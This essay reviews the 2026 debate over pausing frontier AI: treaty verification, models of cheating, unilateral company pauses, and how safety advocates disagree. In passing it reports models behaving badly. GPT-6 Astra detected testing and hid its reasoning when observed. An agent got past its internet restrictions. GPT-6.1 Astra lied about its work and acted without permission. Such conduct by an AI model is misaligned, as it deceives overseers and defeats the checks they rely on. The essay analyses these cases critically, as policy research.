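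That is why the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, by far its most controversial provision. Intelligence agencies would watch for violations, and inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The authors think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Enforcing the ban seems much harder than counting chips, because a researcher can have an idea at home and a government that wants to cheat won't encourage whistleblowers. Without a restriction like this, however, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

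The coalition would first use export controls and sanctions against countries outside the agreement. If these failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a project. The authors acknowledge that their plan would cost industry a great deal, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and give up America's lead. They also admit that governments could abuse their new surveillance powers, but argue that the present race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a serious reply, but it would still be important to choose carefully who conducts the surveillance.

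The authors thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. They also insisted on stopping before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research. By late 2026 that condition was in doubt, because METR had tentatively found that AI help explained most of the acceleration at Anthropic. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that once such systems exist, limits on training matter less and governments have to control how people use finished models.

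### Plan A and the shrinking warning time

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a later and shorter pause. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Research would also be open to scrutiny. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) summarises the plan and asks whether such a pause could last.

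If one country secretly starts racing again during a pause, its rival has only limited time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. But both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

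Inspectors then have to find violations faster, which costs more. If C is now the payoff from mutual restraint, T the payoff from successful cheating, R the payoff from a race and w the response time in months, deterrence requires at least

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

discoveries a month on average. Gan uses payoffs of 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0, so the logarithm is about 0.38, which corresponds to a 32% chance of discovering a violation in time. Countries will pay for this only while it costs less than they gain by cooperating. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, that stops being true when the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause.

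| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after a warning | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

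Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs behind these dates for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The example models a 36-month pause rather than Plan A's five years, and it assumes that temporarily overtaking the leader is decisive. The general result is more trustworthy than the dates, because a growing stock of chips would let a cheater move faster.

If a race is dangerous enough, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused rather than race too, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. With the 75% risk of catastrophe that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can be sustained only from about month 6 to month 10. A treaty enforced by sanctions or sabotage instead of a renewed race might avoid this problem.

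Pausing earlier would also give more warning of a violation. *AI breakout time* uses the Iran nuclear deal's idea of designing an agreement around how long a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability. Since today's models help build their successors, the last steps will probably go faster than the earlier ones. A pause that begins just short of dangerous AI leaves little time to catch a violator, which is a reason to worry about Plan A's late start.

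### Chips that can run models but not train them

If the growing stock of training chips shortens the warning time, governments could halt their production. The academics who proposed a ten-year halt in October 2026 would enforce it this way. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. Some of these chips could have a single approved model built into their circuits.

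Three of the academics defend the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, arguing that governments can control new chips because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it buys its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Under the plan, scientists could still use training chips for declared research in internationally supervised facilities.

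The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a similar option that relies on law alone, a temporary rule requiring American companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers. Lawmakers could introduce this rule much sooner, but a company or a later government could also reverse it much sooner, whereas the chips would make a reversal slow as well as illegal.

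Inference-only chips wouldn't replace inspectors for several years, because governments would still have to find the existing training chips and monitor them until they wore out, using methods that Fithian admits are still in development. AI agents running on inference-only chips could also keep inventing better training methods, which would make any hidden training chips more valuable. The factories would have to cooperate too. The academics assume that the United States and China both want to pause and need only a way to check on each other. That is a big assumption, and one of the academics, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part.

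### How an agreement would end

A country is more likely to join an agreement if it knows how it can leave. But an easy exit makes the agreement less reliable, since a country could use the pause to prepare for a race and then withdraw. The commentary on *Article VI* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It warns that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. It therefore recommends restricting sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips, which last only a few years.

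Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties and found that none specified how the parties would know the treaty had done its job. They mostly set rules for leaving early, and countries have used them. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members don't recognise that withdrawal.

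For AI, Finke compares several conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed date is clear, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safe. A run of years without AI accidents might be better evidence, but it would only cover weaker systems, and somebody who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident deliberately. Experts could judge whether safety research had succeeded, although governments would dislike handing them the decision. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

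A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The clause is meant to let members stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. If there were no such country, Finke would leave it out.

This seems a sensible compromise for governments that aren't sure how dangerous AI is. It also partly addresses Barnett's worry about a pause that never ends. Scher and colleagues would probably find five years too short, since they want a safety field with years of demonstrated success before development resumes. But a renewable term may still serve their aims better than a decades-long treaty that no government signs.

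### Would China agree?

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would use it to overtake the United States. Roussel and colleagues quote an American Enterprise Institute article arguing that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The article noted that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and over $53 billion in investments.

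The objection has some force against a slowdown by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and Finke put the American lead at around seven months in 2026. Gan's estimate of 12 months is longer because it accounts for China having less to copy. Even 12 months would be only the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants, and far short of a decade.

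Gan's model also shows that the kind of slowdown matters. When both countries race, the global risk of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research, the risk falls to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. A cap on monthly risk raises the global risk to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets a less careful rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. The low figures depend on the generous assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. They still show that a short lead can help if a country uses it early.

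The objection applies to a joint slowdown only if there is evidence that China would refuse or cheat. China's best-known response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Its government called the proposal "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. But Amodei had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, so China may have been rejecting his description of China more than the idea of limits. The response doesn't show that China would accept limits, either.

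Later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. This falls far short of a slowdown, but a working incident channel would be a start on confidence-building and transparency, the first steps in Scher and colleagues' staged plan. Amodei thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach with China, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

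China also has reasons to hesitate. A pause that freezes both countries where they are would leave it in second place, and inspectors might learn military secrets. But it would no longer have to fear the United States reaching superintelligence first. According to Fithian, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which makes China unlikely to win a race and makes a secret one harder to win. Americans can't easily use their hardware advantage to dictate terms, because a determined country will probably get around any single control, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues.

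Americans who say China would never agree to slow down are guessing, and so are those who say it would. The United States could find out more by offering a limit that it would accept itself, conditional on inspections in both countries. Trump has so far refused to consider slowing down, which makes his position as much of an obstacle as China's.

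## Should one company slow down alone?

While the United States and China have no agreement, a company that wants a worldwide slowdown could stop on its own and hope that others follow, or it could keep building, try to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and use its lead to make its systems safer. In the autumn of 2026, people who all favoured a global slowdown disagreed about which to choose.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

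Scott Alexander supports a global pause. In his March 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he makes fun of people who confuse that with stopping alone. A supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead.

That autumn Alexander published *Against SURA* on the rationalist forum LessWrong. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", his name for a position that he thought had become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists. thezvi quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them, and their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. A country that takes alignment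 seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China to carry on. Alexander defines SURA's supporters as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

Alexander calls a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. In the Plan C he hopes for, the safety-minded companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can to gain the longest possible lead. They then hold the AI back while they make it safer, and release it just before reckless rivals catch up.

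Alexander thinks Plan A would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C going well. Plan C needs careful people at the leading companies. If those companies stop and those people quit, and there is no global pause, the least careful developers will lead. He also thinks SURA makes even a global pause less likely.

thezvi regards the point about Plan A probably failing as Alexander's strongest. But he expects that reasonable versions of SURA would help both plans, and he denies that there is a consensus for it. In his view even a weak version is a minority position.

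How much a company should risk for a better chance of a global pause depends largely on how things would go without one. Let a be the probability of a global pause, G the chance of survival if there is one, and C the chance if there isn't. If stopping alone raises a by Δa and lowers C by Δc, it improves the overall chance of survival when

Δa × (G − C) > (1 − a − Δa) × Δc.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10%, G is 95%, and stopping alone would add three percentage points to a. Someone who puts C at 75% should then accept a loss of at most about 0.7 points in C. Someone who puts C at 10% should accept a loss of up to almost three points, more than a quarter of that 10%. Alexander is near the optimistic end, since he puts the overall risk of doom at 25% and gives a really good version of Plan C more than a 90% chance of working. If he is right that SURA makes a global pause less likely,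 Δa is negative and stopping alone is a mistake whatever one's estimate of C.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Alexander that he found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution to alignment within a lead of six to twelve months. That is a serious objection to Plan C, since even Amodei wants an extra year or two.

Some of Alexander's critics don't think the question is mainly about probabilities. thezvi says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. But he accepts that at some point the benefits could justify building it.

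In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, says he thinks Plan C is nearly the same in practice as the openly domineering plans of some American technologists, who want their own side to get powerful AI first. He grants that Alexander is far more thoughtful and is trying to do the right thing, but he points out that in both plans, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones. This is a good reason for outsiders to distrust Plan C, and their distrust matters because rivals who see a careful company racing have more reason to race too. But his objection doesn't settle whether Plan C would be safer than leaving the lead to somebody else.

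### Irving's reversible pause

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought that Alexander had attacked the weakest form of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), published on 3 November, describes a stronger one. In this version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its capabilities research, and it moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The pause could cover all frontier training runs, or also smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. If other companies don't pause in response, the company resumes training.

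The company also defines the pause for itself. Irving expects this to be much easier than agreeing on a common definition, because the company can base its definition on how its teams are already divided and avoid disrupting other work. Later it could revise the definition with other companies and governments so that their pauses gradually become compatible.

This version answers much of Alexander's argument, because the careful people stay at the company and the company can return to the race. It also keeps earning money, which would matter a great deal in a long pause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments could hardly leave its chips idle, but it could use more of them to serve customers.

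Alexander could reply that a company should promise to pause if its rivals do, since it risks nothing by being the first to promise. Irving denies that such a promise is always easier to get than a pause by one company alone. To keep the promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which he thinks companies rarely do. To pause alone, a company only has to instruct its own staff.

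This is a good point about starting a pause, but Irving's proposal has the same difficulty when it comes to ending one. The company has to decide whether its rivals have really followed, and how long to give them. If one rival cancels a training run and another promises to consider it, should the company resume? Pausing first still makes a practical difference, because when the evidence is unclear, a company that has only made a promise will probably carry on as before, whereas one that has already paused must decide to restart. It could make that decision easier by announcing a review date and the response it wants from each rival.

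The AI Futures Project wants the United States to do something similar as a country. Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

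### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once made the kind of promise that Alexander thinks can't survive a race. In 2023 it pledged to halt work that might be dangerous, but in February 2026 it weakened the pledge so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company explained the change by saying policymakers had begun to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety. The change didn't stop or restart any work, but it made a future pause less likely.

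OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that in 2025 the company changed its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. By early 2026, both companies had made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals did. This supports Alexander's view that competition weakens a promise to stop alone, but it also complicates Plan C, which relies on careful companies to give up part of their lead for safety. Anthropic's new policy would let it do that if it first decided that its lead was "significant".

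In the summer OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, because GPT-6 Astra had turned out to be extremely good at hacking. As Rodriguez recounts, the tests showed that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company may have good reasons to release a model under such uncertainty, but the episode shows how little a pause achieves if the company doesn't have to act on the results.

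OpenAI slowed down again in September. It paused both training and use of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for separate reasons. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that this model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI kept the underlying base model and hoped to train later versions from it. Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

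thezvi saw an opening for Anthropic, which then had the strongest model. He suggested that it release no new model in its two most capable lines until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI brought out a major upgrade or somebody else caught up. This would have been a reversible pause on releases, much like the one Irving later proposed for research. It didn't happen. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and by early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, found more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

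Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted better security and alignment before it trained the next generation, and it began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

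Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, before Amodei announced it on 30 November. The prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress compared with competitors. Tech Trenches, a very critical blog, accepts that something was probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its main complaint is that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when the work is good enough to resume. This is a problem for Irving too. A company can easily start a pause that it defines for itself, but rivals are unlikely to match it because it is hard for them to see. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming what has stopped.

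Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although an index provider was adding the stock that day, so the delay may have had little to do with it. Investors at least didn't seem to expect the delay to cost much. In Lifland's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. A pause that sacrifices so little is easy for a company to try, but rivals learn little from it about how much the company would give up. Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote that this had likely used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

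No company clearly paused in response to a rival's pause. Anthropic decided on its delay within about a month of OpenAI's September pause, but gave its own reasons. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI responded by proposing future limits but did not announce a matching delay. Rivals did copy a less demanding measure. After Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman promised the same, and OpenAI later announced it would allow at least some form of them.

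Amodei calls his theory of how such copying happens the "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This seems believable for evaluators, who don't cost much, but hiring pressure would have to be far stronger to make a company give up months of progress. thezvi says Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence.

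*Who Can Say No?* gives a more hopeful picture of acting alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older ways of controlling dangerous or important decisions, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But these mechanisms survived, and many others may have failed when nobody copied them. The paper recommends starting with published decisions and named people who can stop a project, but doesn't ask any company to slow down.

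The record of 2026 gives some support to Alexander's doubt that a pause by one company would spread. But none of the companies offered the pause Irving described, so the record doesn't refute him. They stopped work to fix their own problems and didn't tell rivals what response would make them stop for longer. They did show that they can pause part of their work and move staff without collapsing. For a company with a lead, a short pause with outside checks and a public invitation to rivals seems worth trying. An open-ended stop with no plan for what to do if it fails is much harder to justify, unless Plan C is nearly hopeless.

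### Leaving or staying

SURA also applies to employees, and the year's best-known resignation suggests that quitting can raise a lot of awareness. Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested and wrote on 8 September that the companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views.

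Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later. The timing may be a coincidence, since he gave other reasons for it, but thezvi thinks resigning and raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon gave up money to leave, which made his warning more believable. But later resignations will probably attract less attention, and each one removes someone who might have objected from inside.

Employees can also raise the alarm without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for failures in alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. If an employee can say this publicly and keep a job that makes the models safer, Alexander's case for staying is fairly strong. It is weaker for someone who works on capabilities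 or whose employer would punish such a statement.

### Promises to pause if others do

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He wanted the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that it would halt frontier development "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". Trazzi thought this was a reasonable request given what Hassabis had already said about AI safety. He later wrote that Hassabis had finally agreed to pause if everyone else did.

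Suppose every company promises to pause if all the others pause. They can all keep that promise without pausing, and the race continues. If each company instead promises to pause once all the others have made the same promise, the pause starts when the last one signs. Trazzi's demand was closer to this second kind of promise. Hassabis's answer, if Trazzi reported it exactly, was the first kind, so someone else would still have to pause first.

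A single company can also easily block a pledge that requires every company to join. If each of five companies had an 80% chance of signing and decided independently, all five would sign about 33% of the time, and at least four would sign about 74% of the time. Real companies would influence each other, so these figures are only a guide, but a pledge that takes effect when most of the leading companies join has a much better chance. Its signatories would accept some risk from the company that stayed out, and they could limit that risk by agreeing to resume if it caught up.

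Anthropic's own offer in June had the same weakness. Tech Trenches says it applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Even if they all agreed, they would have to check on each other, and Anthropic itself warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times. Without a way to check, the evidence that everyone had paused would be as ambiguous as Irving says.

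A leader's promise may also lapse when the leader leaves. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to work on broader questions about advanced AI and its governance, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. His statement is still useful evidence that someone who ran a frontier company was willing to pause, but it doesn't bind his successor. A company that wanted such a promise to last could put it in its published safety policy and say which companies count as "everyone", though it could later rewrite that policy, as Anthropic did in February.

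Amodei has made a promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do. In the November essay, he says he believes AI can be built safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He doesn't say there what evidence would change the company's mind, or who besides Anthropic would judge it.

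## Where people worried about existential risk divide, and why

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Other people in the existential-risk community want everyone to stop until somebody shows how to build it safely. They fear the same catastrophe but disagree about who bears the burden of proof. There are several positions between these two.

### The debate of September 2023

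In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible or whether it would help. Alexander, who summarised the debate the following month, pointed out that an outsider might have expected them to favour a pause almost automatically.

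Alexander sorted the participants' opinions into five groups. The first was support for a simple pause, like the six-month one in that year's open letter. No participant defended it, although many had signed the letter, and he concluded that they had signed to show support for something else. Supporters of a "surgical" pause wanted it to start just before dangerous AI arrived, when safety researchers would have the best models to study, and to last no longer than the careful developers' lead over the rest. David Manheim proposed a "regulatory" pause, which would last until a government agency was ready to monitor frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines. A fourth group wanted a total stop, because a deceptive AI might fool the regulator or escape from the regulator's computers. The last group, which included Belrose, wanted no pause.

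Alexander was willing to consider a surgical or regulatory pause. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. But he also thought that if humanity never got AI, it had more than a 50% chance of dying out or falling into serious decline within a century. One reader objected that the evidence he cited for decline came nowhere near supporting the 50% figure, which seems right. The figure matters because anyone who believes it will want AI fairly soon.

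Manheim came away thinking that participants differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. Optimists about alignment opposed pausing, while most pessimists would have accepted evidence that a particular system was safe. He hoped new evidence would eventually lead them to agree.

Because of the evidence of 2026, people who wanted to save the pause for the last moment now have to decide whether that moment has come. After METR reported in November on the acceleration at Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, began to treat an explosion of AI capabilities in 2027 as his baseline scenario. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thought many people had changed their forecasts too much, though he also saw a substantial risk of passing the point of no return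 in 2027. If Christiano is right, supporters of a surgical pause should want it to begin almost immediately.

Others think there is still plenty of time. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker wrote the same month, in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), that he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

### Five positions in late 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if the first failure of a superintelligent system kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for PauseAI, also puts the burden of proof on developers. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a collection of interviews with AI safety experts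 (McLean, 2024), she says she will assume AI can cause problems unless she knows why it can't.

Astral Codex Ten quotes PauseAI as asking primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. Opponents nonetheless often accuse this group of wanting America to stop while China races ahead. The campaign is still active, and PauseAI's British branch called a "March Against AI Extinction" in London for 21 November, according to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026).

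Barnett raised a difficulty for this position in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He wrote that he knew of no method that could strictly prove a new AI system safe, since the system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If a law demanded proof, the ban would continue by default. Supporters of a stop can reasonably reply that nobody should build something so dangerous without good evidence of its safety, but they then need to say what evidence short of proof would be enough.

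The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to negotiate a long slowdown. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo thinks a race would create enormous problems, including mass unemployment, a third world war and AI systems that nobody can control, and he calls a verified agreement the least bad plan he knows of. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests that economic output could still double every year under the slowdown. Companies would continue slowly towards superintelligence and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), would be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that training produces.

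Kokotajlo's new forecast creates a problem for his plan, because the agreement in the scenario begins in 2029, two years after the explosion he now treats as his baseline. Lifland's proposal to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate afterwards fits that forecast better.

Alexander introduced the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's latest ranking of the options. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. The second choice is easy to miss in his argument against stopping alone, but it puts his position closer to Irving's than the titles of their essays suggest.

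Karnofsky is the best-known defender of a conditional pause, but he wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. Developers would stop improving AI's general capabilities, including through better algorithms, and manufacturers would stop making the chips most useful for large training runs. The pause would last until people knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and they would pause again before reaching the next danger.

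But Karnofsky didn't expect everyone to share his views, and he was much less sure about a partial pause. He thought a US law against larger training runs would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement at first, but that a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to reverse it. A badly designed pause might collapse and make the race more intense.

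That was why Karnofsky promoted conditional commitments, which he thought could win over even people who expected to solve alignment in time or cared mainly about staying ahead of other countries. He also said that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough and that governments would need to regulate. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to read his case for company commitments carefully, although his preferred policy would have stopped both companies' main work.

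Companies have since weakened some of these commitments, so a conditional pause probably needs government support. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at pause protests in 2026, suggests that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then other countries. He therefore agrees partly with Karnofsky and partly with Kokotajlo.

Alexander's five groups did not include Amodei's position, which is to pace AI development while staying at the frontier. In his second essay, Amodei argues that developers can make disaster more or less likely by how they train, test and monitor their models. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a careful company does some good by building AI, and more if others copy it. Amodei also thinks that refusing to build AI would deprive people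 of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

Amodei's position changed considerably in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, responded with an essay about the "pause-shaped hole" in his argument. By September he wanted to slow AI down as well as speed politics up, but he never addressed the gap she had identified.

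The people who don't want to slow down are a mixed group. Decker thinks companies can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring, or by delaying when something looks risky, but that they can do this only with a comfortable lead. He warns that others would catch up if the leaders paused, which is mainly an argument against the leaders pausing on their own and leaves room for companies to slow down when necessary. Mechanize, a company co-founded by Barnett that wants to automate all work, sponsored Decker's post, though he promises that his views are independent.

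A more thorough opponent goes by antra and is one of the main contributors to a group called Anima Labs. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a supporter of pausing describes a long conversation with antra, who agrees that AI is moving too fast and is fairly sure things won't go well, but expects a pause to make them worse. The temptation to cheat would be enormous because AI, unlike a nuclear deterrent, is useful even when kept secret. Strict regulation would push researchers and chips onto the black market, and antra doubts that governments could restrict training for more than three or four years before somebody defected. The conversation left the supporter more doubtful about pausing.

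The comparison with nuclear weapons is a good one, but inspectors would still have a reasonable chance of finding the chips for a large training run, so antra is too quick to conclude that cheating can't be controlled. If antra is right that a pause could last three or four years, that would also be a long time for safety research.

### Why they disagree

Much of the division among people worried about existential risk comes from how hard they think alignment is. thezvi thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but solvable with the company's methods. If they are much harder, a careful company will still build the same dangerous thing, only a little more carefully. A pause of a few years therefore appeals mainly to people who think a few more years of work would be enough, while those who doubt that anyone will solve alignment soon need a stop with no end date.

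New evidence hasn't settled this disagreement, partly because both sides can explain the same behaviour. In 2023 Belrose thought it was a good sign for alignment that developers had succeeded in getting language models to behave. Others replied that such training might produce models that say nice things while keeping different goals. By 2026 the argument was about models behaving badly. A commenter called vogel said that tests in which agents hack other computers are like locking somebody with a drinking problem in a liquor store. Anthropic's Fable did no such hacking on vogel's own computer, even when left unsupervised with hard problems. That is some evidence that the tests exaggerate how often models misbehave, but it is much less reassuring about what they would do with more power, since people will put powerful agents in many tempting situations.

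People also disagree about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. Krueger told McLean it was highly plausible that less than a month would separate a world with merely disruptive AI from one with superhuman systems out of control. Ajeya Cotra, who also researches AI risk, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. If Cotra is right, a conditional pause could work, because testers would have time to notice a warning sign and governments to react. If Krueger is right, the pause might come too late, and it would be safer to stop well before the danger. But expecting a sudden jump can also lead people to oppose a pause, as Belrose did, if they think the pause would cause it.

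A third disagreement is about working inside AI companies. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Alexander and Decker would partly agree, since both want careful companies to have a lead they can use to work on safety. But according to thezvi, Amodei accepts that a company can set a good example from second place. So Heck's remark is too strong, at least about setting an example, though a company in second place has less time to work on safety before somebody else reaches superintelligence.

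Critics worry more about the combined effect of these careful companies. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared the situation to one in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Five of the people McLean interviewed thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and three thought the AI safety community was too cosy with them. Vitalik Buterin suspects a deeper change in the community, from trying to build large coalitions to relying on small ones, and relying on a few companies suits only people who trust them.

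People also divide over how much they trust governments. One reader of the 2023 debate wondered whether many arguments about pausing depended mainly on whether someone trusted companies more than governments. Elmore prefers to persuade the public because she thinks clever deals behind the scenes usually go wrong. Quintin Pope, another participant in the debate, feared that regulation would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safe companies. He would support rules that helped small laboratories catch up, which is almost the opposite of what Decker wants.

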